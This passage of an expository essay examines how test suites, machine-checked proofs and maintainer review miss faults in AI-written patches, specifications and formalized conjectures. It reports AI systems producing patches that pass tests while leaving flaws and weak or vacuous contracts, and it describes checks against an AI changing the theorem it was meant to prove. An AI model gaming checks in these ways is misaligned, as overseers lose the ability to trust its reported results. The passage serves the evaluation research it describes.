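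Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so 45.3% is not an estimate for security patches in general. The effect of removing a single check is more informative, because the patches stay the same. Without the comparison of outputs, the average solved rate rises by 8.1 points. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that only this check had rejected, and none fixed the flaw. In 15, the agent had changed code downstream of the flaw and left the program's behaviour wrong, and in the other 3 it had added a condition that also rejected valid inputs. Codex solved about 126 tasks, so without this check about 144 of its patches would have been accepted, and one in eight of those would have been wrong.

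Even the full set of checks missed some faults. The researchers reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the accepted Codex patches and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, the winning system in the AI Cyber Challenge, only partly fixed the cause.

### How often a wrong patch passes

The share of accepted patches that turned out wrong is different from f, the share of unsound patches that the tests accept. Each of these studies reports enough to estimate f, assuming that every patch that failed the tests was unsound and that the stricter judgement was right. In SWE-PROOF, for example, 291 patches survived the audit, and the other 209 count as unsound. The hidden tests accepted 134 of those 209, so f is about 64%.

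| Check | Share of accepted patches that were wrong | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified | 32% | 64% |
| Automatic checks on Claude Code's security patches | 38% | 67% |
| Automatic checks on MultiRetrieval's security patches | 46% | 81% |
| PatchBench, crash test only (average of 11 agents) | 45% | 69% |
| PatchBench, everything except the output comparison | 15% | 15% |

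With f at 64%, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is sound by only about 1.6, against 20 when f is 5%.

The agents had already removed the easy mistakes, which is partly why f is so high. In SWE-PROOF, the agent could run the project's existing tests before submitting its patch, so the unsound patches that reached the hidden tests mostly had less obvious faults. The same suite might catch nearly all of a careless programmer's errors. The two figures for the AI Cyber Challenge are also somewhat inflated, because each agent could produce up to nine patches for a flaw, giving a wrong patch up to nine chances to get through.

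None of these numbers covers patches that do what the issue says but that a project's maintainers would turn down for other reasons.

### When a difference is not an error

The accuracy of the figures in the table depends on how accurately patches were judged to be wrong, and many of those judgements relied on comparing a patch with a reference solution. But two correct programs can behave differently. If an issue asks for an error message when the user enters a negative number, the developers may have written "invalid value" and the agent "number must be positive". A test that compares the two will report a difference, though both do what the issue asks.

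Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which started from 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified and generated new tests to look for differences between each patch and the reference solution. It found differences for 260 patches. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. So anywhere from 29% to 95% of the 77 could be wrong, depending on the undecided cases. If only 29% of the patches overturned in SWE-PROOF were wrong, the share of wrong patches among the accepted ones would fall from 31.5% to about 9%.

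That is probably too pessimistic, since Ma and colleagues took more care over which differences to count. Their procedure discards a counterexample if it tests something the task doesn't require. The auditor also worked from a specification that other models had already challenged, looking for demands that the issue doesn't make. However, the model that wrote the specification had seen the reference solution and the hidden tests, so it may have turned some of the developers' incidental choices into requirements. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informal intention. The auditor can also miss counterexamples, which causes errors in the other direction.

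The worry is greater for their results on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks. The audit overturned more than 70% of the accepted patches there, cutting the share of solved tasks from 61.2% to 17.4%. They attribute this to hidden tests that exercise less of the changed behaviour. But the reference solutions change 146 lines on average, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified, while the issues are about equally long. A developer who writes ten times as much code from instructions of the same length has to make many more choices that the instructions don't specify, and an agent that chooses differently may look wrong.

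Other researchers reduce the problem by limiting what they compare. EvalPlus discards inputs that the task doesn't allow, so it doesn't penalize a program for how it handles, say, a negative length. PatchBench compares only the program's final output, not its intermediate steps, and its makers edited each reference solution by hand to remove changes unrelated to the flaw. *SWE-ABS* describes a method for writing new tests that are meant to be independent of quirks in the reference solution. Its developers read the results for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, found 53 tasks with new tests that still depended on such quirks, and revised or removed those tests. According to Wu and colleagues, the revised suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

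The experts in the AI Cyber Challenge could accept a patch that looked nothing like the reference, so their figures are less open to this objection. But human judgement also has limits. In an earlier experiment that Wu and colleagues report, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assessing each one, and all five agreed on only 118.

These results leave the exact rate of false acceptance uncertain, but premise 2 still fails. The edge colours in the image library and the 18 Codex patches are errors on any reading of the task, and all of them passed checks that people use in practice.

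### Sound patches that fail

Benchmark tests that require a quirk of the reference solution will reject sound patches that lack it. A 2026 audit by OpenAI suggests that this is common. In February of that year, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined those tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

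An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the task itself before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

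The faults were mainly of four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of implementation that the instructions never mention, so they reject many patches that work.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

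Only the low-coverage tests cause false acceptance. The other three mainly cause false rejection, because an agent that follows the instructions can still fail. Passing the tests is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a patch to be sound.

Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Both figures are far below the 70% of accepted patches that Ma and colleagues overturned on the Python tasks of the same benchmark, but the two audits covered different problems. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which help find tests that reject sound patches but not tests that accept every patch. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the full review, so the benchmark may contain more tests that accept wrong patches than OpenAI counted.

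*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes a separate audit of every task, which estimated that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the developers had chosen.

The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If between 27.4% and 34.1% are broken, at least 8 to 14% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Weak tests explain some of these passes. A model may also have seen the developers' code in training and remembered the details that the prompt left out. OpenAI had reported that on the older benchmark, models that had seen the problems did better because they had information needed to pass underspecified tests. An agent without that information could write an equally good patch and fail.

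OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and traces many of the benchmark's faults to how its tasks were created. Developers and maintainers often settle the details of a change in long discussions, then write tests for the solution they agreed on. Those tests work well enough for the project, but they were never meant to check every other way of meeting the request.

Sound patches can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with requirements. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and Nafis used such copies to test the *harness*, the software that applies a patch, runs the tests and records the result. An exact copy should pass, so any recorded failure is an error in the harness. In one large archive of results, on bugs for which both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced exact copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures,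 against 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Harness errors would therefore have distorted any comparison of the two models based on the archived results. Most of the other failures were genuine. Nafis reran a random sample of 160, and of the 152 that gave a clear result, 147 failed again.

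## What a machine-checked proof adds and what it leaves open

A mathematical proof can close the evaluation gap that test suites leave. Someone first writes the stated requirements in a mathematical language, producing a *formal specification*. A person or an AI system then proves that the program meets the specification on every possible input, and a machine checks the proof, so nobody has to trust its author. This is the best support premise 2 can get. It doesn't help with premise 3, because a proof checker compares the program only with the specification, not with the program's purpose.

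### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Leo de Moura, its chief architect, gives a small example in *Lean* (2026). A number n is odd if there is a k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, a user has to supply k. Lean accepts k = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 is 3, and rejects k = 2. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one against fixed rules. The software that helps people find proofs, including any AI system, is outside the kernel, so a mistake there can produce a faulty proof but can't get it accepted.

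In February 2026, a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing data with the Lean version returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes. It is a partial post-condition, in the sense used earlier for sorting, because it would also hold for a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. The Lean version had also passed zlib's test suite, which is a reason to think it does more than copy its input.

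In Dafny, another language for verified programs, the programmer attaches a contract to each piece of code. A "requires" clause, or precondition, states what the code may assume about its input, and an "ensures" clause, or postcondition, states what must be true when the code finishes. Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. Dafny accepts the program if Z3 can show that all the formulas hold. Users have to trust more software than with Lean, because both the translation into formulas and the solver could contain faults.

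Lean's guarantee has conditions too. A user can fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an unproved assumption, or add new axioms. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, so counts a solution only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, also compare the submitted theorem with a separately stored copy of the original, in case an AI system has changed what it was supposed to prove. They reject a shortcut that trusts compiled code, rather than Lean's kernel, to do a calculation. Screening another system's results for this shortcut removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs.

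The kernel can be faulty. 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* reports that an attempt to refute a famous conjecture about whole numbers exposed an error in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed in version 4.32.2. Lean has several independently written kernels, and a false proof would have to exploit an error in each of them to pass them all. So machine-checked proofs still leave an evaluation gap, but it is far smaller than the gaps in the test suites of the last section.

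### Objections from before AI

People argued about the value of such proofs long before AI systems could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that mathematicians don't trust a theorem just because somebody has published a proof. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and they find mistakes along the way. Proofs about programs, the three argued, are so long and dull that nobody does this for them. They imagined a programmer who gives a few hundred lines of code to a verifier and comes back to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also observed that people's needs are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step.

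Modern proof checkers answer the complaint about unread proofs well. Once the kernel has checked a proof, people can focus on the kernel, the shared definitions and the statement of the theorem, which are much shorter and used by many people. Something like the old social process has developed around Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, which has more than 750 contributors. Mathlib has also helped mathematicians who doubted their own proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who had "some small lingering doubts" about a theorem, asked for a formal check, and a team led by Johan Commelin completed it with only minor corrections. The informal step remains, however. De Moura expects AI to write programs, proofs and even draft specifications, but he leaves humans to read the specification and confirm that it is what they meant.

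The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued more broadly in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof can show that the designers' model of the world fits the world itself. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets a specification, but the specification is written in terms of that simplified model, and the program has to act in the real world. Smith's best-known example is the American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. With an environment gap like this, a program could have processed the radar echoes exactly as specified and still raised the alarm, because nobody had thought of the moon.

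James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argues that a proof can be about a program as an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether a particular chip behaves as the proof assumes. Ten computer scientists, including Susan Gerhart, who helped prove the theorem on reliable and valid tests, answered with an angry letter. They complained mainly that Fetzer had attacked a claim that people in the field don't make, since they know their proofs depend on assumptions about the machine. In replying this way, they accepted Fetzer's main point but denied that it was new. Later projects have also reduced the number of assumptions. The CompCert compiler, for instance, comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning, so a proof about the source code carries over to the compiled version.

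### Programs verified against almost nothing

These critics were mostly thinking of specifications that people had written with some care. AI systems now often write the program, the specification and the proof together. This allows a cruder failure, in which the proof is correct but the specification requires almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task of returning the largest number in a list.

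Suppose the program always returns 0. If the contract has no ensures clause, Dafny still checks that the program stops and never reads beyond the end of the list. The program meets both conditions, so Dafny accepts it. Now suppose the contract has an ensures clause that requires the result to satisfy a predicate (a named condition) called MaxCorrect. If the specification defines MaxCorrect to mean "the result is not negative", the program still passes with a valid proof, even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

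The table extends the example to stronger conditions.

| What the contract ensures | A wrong answer it allows for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number |
| The result is not negative | 0 |
| No number in the list is greater than the result | 100 |
| The result is in the list | 3 |
| The last two conditions together | None |

Even the complete condition needs a suitable precondition. An empty list has no largest number, so no program can meet the condition unless the contract requires a non-empty list. A mistaken precondition can also make a proof worthless. If a contract requires something impossible, such as a list that is both empty and non-empty, every program satisfies the contract because no input meets the precondition.

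To see how common weak contracts are, Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 system by Li and colleagues. In that system, a language model writes a program in Dafny and the system translates it into Python. They checked whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the program had any ensures clause, and whether at least one such clause referred to a predicate or function in the accompanying specification file.

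| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier (share of all attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has an ensures clause (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Clause refers to the specification file (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The cause seems to be the example the system gives the model to imitate. The example has no ensures clause and puts the expected results in "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs, and the model copied this pattern. Li and colleagues had designed the system that way, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of summarizing such a system by its acceptance rate, not the system itself.

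A proof can be meaningful without a reference, so the 1.9% is not the share of proofs that mean anything. If a program should double a number x, the clause "the result equals 2 × x" is a complete requirement, even though it refers to no separate file. A clause can also refer to a predicate that is true of everything, in which case it requires nothing. The middle row of the table shows a clearer problem. About nine in ten accepted programs had no ensures clause, so the verifier proved nothing about which answer they return.

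Most of these programs still worked. On HumanEval's original tests, 94.2% of the accepted programs without an ensures clause passed, compared with 80.2% of those with one, perhaps because the model wrote contracts for harder problems. But this evidence came from the tests, not the verifier. The verifier accepted 1,625 programs, and only 1,270 programs passed the extended tests from EvalPlus, so at least 355 of the accepted programs (22%) gave a wrong answer on some test.

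Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose contract doesn't refer to the specification file. They used it to produce Rust programs, then ran hidden tests on those in which every component had a verified contract. Of these programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed on a set of short programming tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on contest problems from the VeriContest benchmark.

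If the tools worked properly, every one of these programs did what its specification required, so bad specifications are the most obvious explanation for the failures. But the figures don't rule out faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects a program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. OpenAI's audit of another benchmark found that its tests were wrong surprisingly often. Vempaty and colleagues use the failure rates as a proxy for bad specifications and don't try to separate the possible causes.

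The other 1,316 VeriContest programs had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues evaluated them more strictly, in part by turning each ensures clause into a small program and checking that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 (40.7%) passed. Since all of them had working code and an accepted proof, the rest probably had a contract that was too weak or otherwise wrong. Those programs seemed correct, but their proofs contributed less than the word "verified" suggests. The SWE-PROOF audit found the same weakness in specifications that an agent had written for itself.

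### Misformalized conjectures

A formal statement of a conjecture can fail to express what the mathematicians meant. This happens even though conjectures ought to be easier to specify than software, because they are usually short and many people have thought about them. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection public since May 2025, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution, but the maintainers have had to correct 291 such errors, called *misformalizations*.

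They sort these errors into three levels. In a *translation* error, the original text is accurate and explicit, and the mistake is in the Lean version. In an *underspecified* problem, the text is accurate but leaves out details that experts would supply. In a *source* error, the text isn't what its author intended.

| Level | Type of error | Number corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
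| Translation | Meaning of Lean's terms | 103 | A condition on a polynomial's coefficients also covers the zeros beyond its last term |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | A hypothesis in the text is missing from the Lean version |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The text means "for all large enough N" but leaves this unwritten |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | A later copy of a problem loses the words "at most" |
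| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The text omits a bound, which makes the problem trivial |

Translation errors make up 87% of the total. Many come from small differences between Lean's conventions and those of ordinary mathematics. One definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean, x² + x + 1 also has coefficients for x³, x⁴ and so on, all of them zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true simply because none exist. Division in Lean also depends on the type of number. The expression 1/2 × 2 equals 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0.

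When a problem asks the solver to fill in a value, such as the smallest n with some property, "the smallest n with that property" is a provably correct but useless answer. Moalla and colleagues did not count such solutions, and rewrote or dropped the problems. *Formal Conjectures* also acknowledges that Lean can confirm that an answer leads to a valid proof, but not that the answer is informative.

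### A refutation of the wrong Poincaré conjecture

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture concerns spaces that look like ordinary four-dimensional space close up. The conjecture is that any such space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere, in a loose sense that allows continuous stretching and shrinking, is also the same as that sphere in a much stricter, smooth sense. The collection listed the conjecture as open. Moalla and colleagues gave the Lean statement to h1, a system in which a language model revises a proof until the checker accepts it, and h1 refuted that statement with a short proof.

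The statement lacked the *Hausdorff condition*, which requires that any two different points have surrounding regions that don't overlap. A line with two origins, which is a number line with two separate points at zero, violates the condition because any region around one zero overlaps every region around the other. Textbooks usually include the condition in the definition of a manifold, the kind of space the conjecture is about, so a mathematician writing on paper doesn't need to mention it, but in Lean the author has to add it. Lean's *3D smooth Poincaré conjecture (Perelman)*, a separate statement of the three-dimensional case, includes the word "Hausdorff".

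Without the condition, the statement was false because it also covered spaces that have the loose shape of a sphere but are not spheres. The refutation was valid but has no bearing on the Poincaré conjecture. The maintainers have since added the missing condition and a counterexample to the old version.

Nobody believed for long that h1 had settled a famous problem, because a short refutation of a famous conjecture is suspicious. A flaw in an obscure problem would be harder to notice. An AI system that attempts every statement in a collection is also more likely to settle the flawed ones, since they are often the easiest. So even if few statements in a collection are wrong, a large share of the apparent solutions may solve the wrong problem. h1 settled eight problems that the collection listed as open, two of them only after somebody had repaired the statement. Moalla and colleagues name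 at least ten statements with defects. *Formal Conjectures* calls for manual inspection whenever somebody claims to have settled an open problem.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle found a proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives the formal statement, which starts with several different whole numbers, all at least 3. Subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals of the results must give a total of at least 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number can then be written as a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power of each number at most once. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

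The answer may depend on which powers are allowed. If the zeroth power counts, each chosen number supplies a 1, since 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ all equal 1, so 6 can be written as 4 + 1 + 1. If the powers have to start at the first, 6 can't be made from 3, 4 and 7. The problem is only about large numbers, so 6 isn't a counterexample, but the extra 1s make it easier to form numbers that would otherwise be missed.

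Erdős and three co-authors posed the harder version in a 1996 paper, and Erdős posed the easier one in two 1997 problem collections. Aristotle proved the easier version within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of that version, so it followed from a known result.

Nguyễn (2025) opened a thread on the Lean forum titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for an expert to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But the proof did not appear to address the version in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it.

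*Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Such a hypothesis can make a theorem easier to prove than it should be, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so it did no harm. The collection now has separate theorems for the solved version and the harder version.

Aristotle's proof was valid, but people disagreed about whether it solved "Erdős Problem 124". Two versions of the problem had been published, and a proof checker can't determine which one the name refers to. Some other Erdős problems were worded in ways that didn't match the intended question even before anyone wrote them in Lean.

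### Statements fixed in advance

People can examine a formal statement thoroughly before anyone has a proof, and they have examined some statements very thoroughly. This is the best reason not to conclude from these cases that every formal statement is suspect.

A good example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. Such a map has a quantity at each point called the Jacobian determinant, and the map can be undone near any point where it isn't zero. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) gives the conjecture as the claim that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse given by polynomials. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample found with the help of the AI system Claude Fable.

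A Lean proof refuted a statement of the conjecture that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, so whoever wrote that statement could not have adjusted it to suit the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently checked the same map in another proof checker, Isabelle/HOL. The result could be mistaken only if both formal versions or both checkers were wrong in ways that happened to favour the same map. The counterexample is also an explicit set of formulas, so anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Together, these checks leave hardly any room for a requirement gap.

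The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much it matters to examine the formal statement. OpenAI's 2026 Lean-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force used the collection's existing statement, changing only such things as names and notation. A different Lean version of the problem, in another public collection, appears to be useless. In a forum discussion, Skrivan (2026) noticed that its condition for a smooth solution required a real number to equal infinity. Since no real number does, Lean would accept a "proof" of a few lines that smooth solutions never exist.

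Several practices make a formal statement more trustworthy. In *Formal Conjectures*, 36% of the statements are simple tests and basic facts about the definitions, and nearly all of these have proofs. Someone who defines "polynomial with odd coefficients" incorrectly and then tries to prove that x² + x + 1 is one will discover the mistake at once. On the Lean forum, Rute (2025) discussed putting each open problem in its own file, so that anyone could see whether a claimed solution had changed the theorem or added axioms. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdos* likewise provides its conjectures in Lean beforehand, and a model must prove each conjecture or its negation.

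An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* gives some idea of the remaining risk. It found 14 that were unfaithful to the original. Seven had changed slightly but were still at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. So a proof would have been misleading for at most three of the 14. The four unprovable statements are more dangerous where a refutation also counts as a solution, as the Poincaré case showed. Half of the sample was tests, basic facts and textbook results, so the rate for research problems may differ. The audit may also have missed some errors.

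In software, a simple program sometimes plays the role of a well-examined conjecture. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree-shaped data structure, and asked an AI system for a more efficient version with a proof that the two always give the same result. The system produced 70 lines of code and proof. A reader can find out what the new code computes by reading the original three lines. This works when somebody can write a slow but obviously right version. No such version exists for a payroll system or a medical record, and the specification may be new, long and written by an AI system, with no person having read it.

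## Needs that nobody wrote down

Neither more tests nor a proof can settle premise 3, that an output that meets the stated requirements serves its purpose. Researchers have therefore brought in judges who look at more than the tests cover, such as a software project's maintainers or security experts who attack the finished program.

### Four ways requirements miss a purpose

Requirements can omit a need. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which AI agents had to rewrite the part of a Java application that imports archives uploaded by users. The specification required the program to read each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data, and didn't mention security. The model Kimi K3 wrote a solution, tested it with 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used the YAML library's default settings, which let an uploaded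 file make the program create almost any kind of Java object. An attacker can sometimes use this to take over the server. The solution failed all four hidden security tests, while two other models used the library's safe mode and passed every test.

Requirements can also be ambiguous. Suppose a specification lets an administrator list the websites a program may contact, but doesn't cover what happens when the list is empty. One program might contact any site and another might contact none. Both fit the wording, but at most one does what the administrator wants. In an audit of failed attempts, Wu, Ge and colleagues found that the model GLM-5.3 took the permissive option whenever the specification was ambiguous.

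Two requirements can conflict, and then somebody has to decide which matters more. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received extra security requirements along with ordinary programming tasks. One program it wrote required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test for that task used the password "pass1", so the program failed, as would any other that enforced the minimum.

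Finally, a project's needs change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C++ project that wanted a single new function, LOG_WARNING, to print every warning to standard error. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used LOG_WARNING for the first line and wrote the others directly to standard error. Users see the right text today, but if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each long warning will be saved. The project's maintainer would refuse the patch for this reason.

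### Why people leave the obvious unsaid

Someone who asks for an import feature doesn't usually add that it mustn't delete other users' archives or switch the menus into another language. A full list of things a program shouldn't do would be endless, and the few unusual requirements would be hard to find in it. Leaving these things out does little harm among people with the same training, because the listener fills them in. Mathematicians likewise write "manifold" without adding the Hausdorff condition.

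Some needs go unsaid because the requester doesn't know about them. A shop owner who has never heard of YAML can't ask for its safe mode. Experienced developers leave things out too, often because they no longer notice them. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, lists preferences that developers often leave unstated, including reusing a project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that catch bugs.

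### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to *merge*, or accept into its code, and they consider more than whether the tests pass. In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used maintainers' judgement to check the results of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The study covered five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

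METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from, and mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They ignored missing tests, because METR hadn't asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, and without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

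The size of the gap depends partly on the adjustment, which assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches as often as they reject good human ones. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55 to 81%, which would put the example model's adjusted score between 42 and 62%. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches, since these were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

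METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and got similar results when it counted every patch rated above 80%. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so strictness about final details explains little of the gap. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that result could reflect either the project's standards or that person's.

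### Faulty function and poor quality

The 24 points combine two kinds of failure. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem described in the issue, an evaluation gap like those found in audits of test coverage. Others worked, but the maintainers found the code too long or contrary to the project's standards. These rejections show a requirement gap, because those standards weren't in the issue or the tests.

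Some needs are hard to classify as written or unwritten. METR separately recorded patches that broke other parts of a project. Few issues include a requirement not to damage anything else, but a project's documentation usually describes what the other parts should do. Similarly, a patch that violates a project's written style guide breaks a stated requirement, even if the issue doesn't repeat the rule.

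The balance between the two kinds varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor code quality as their only problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably worse code than Anthropic's models by the maintainers' standards.

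METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. Newer models may do better.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

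In a smaller study from August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these had the following problems:

| Problem | Patches affected (of 4) |
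|---|---|
| Core function wrong | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 |

Most of the problems here were requirement gaps. The result looks much worse than the later one, in which about half of the passing patches were acceptable, but the earlier reviewers counted missing tests against a patch and had no human patches for comparison. Four patches are also too few for a reliable rate. METR estimated that a developer would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so even a patch that isn't ready to merge could save some work.

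### Merge decisions as evidence

Merge decisions made outside such studies are harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines the reasons maintainers gave for closing pull requests they had marked as low-quality AI work. Some reasons were problems with the code, such as failing to build or not fixing the problem. Other reasons were unrelated to whether the code worked, such as a violation of the project's AI policy, a principled objection to AI contributions, or the change looking AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment. METR's reviewers didn't know which patches came from an AI system, so their decisions are better evidence about the patches themselves.

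Maintainers can also accept too much. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studies changes by agents that were meant to reorganize existing code without altering what it does. Developers merged 73.5% of them. Some of the merged changes triggered new warnings from a security scanner, and the developers left no visible discussion of those warnings. The warnings may have been false alarms, but a merge without discussion is little evidence that anyone considered them. Human review is therefore another check that can wrongly accept or reject a change.

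### Code that works but isn't secure

Security is easier to measure than code quality because researchers can attack a program and see whether the attack succeeds. They can also run functional and security tests on the same programs to measure how often a user who checked only whether the code worked would accept a vulnerable program.

BaxBench does this for the server side of web applications, with attacks written by experts. According to results quoted in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that were both correct and secure on 56% of tasks when the instructions didn't mention security. When the instructions named the weaknesses to avoid, 81% of the programs worked and 69% were both correct and secure. Another benchmark, SusVibes, turns past security fixes in Python projects into 186 larger tasks, each with functional and security tests.

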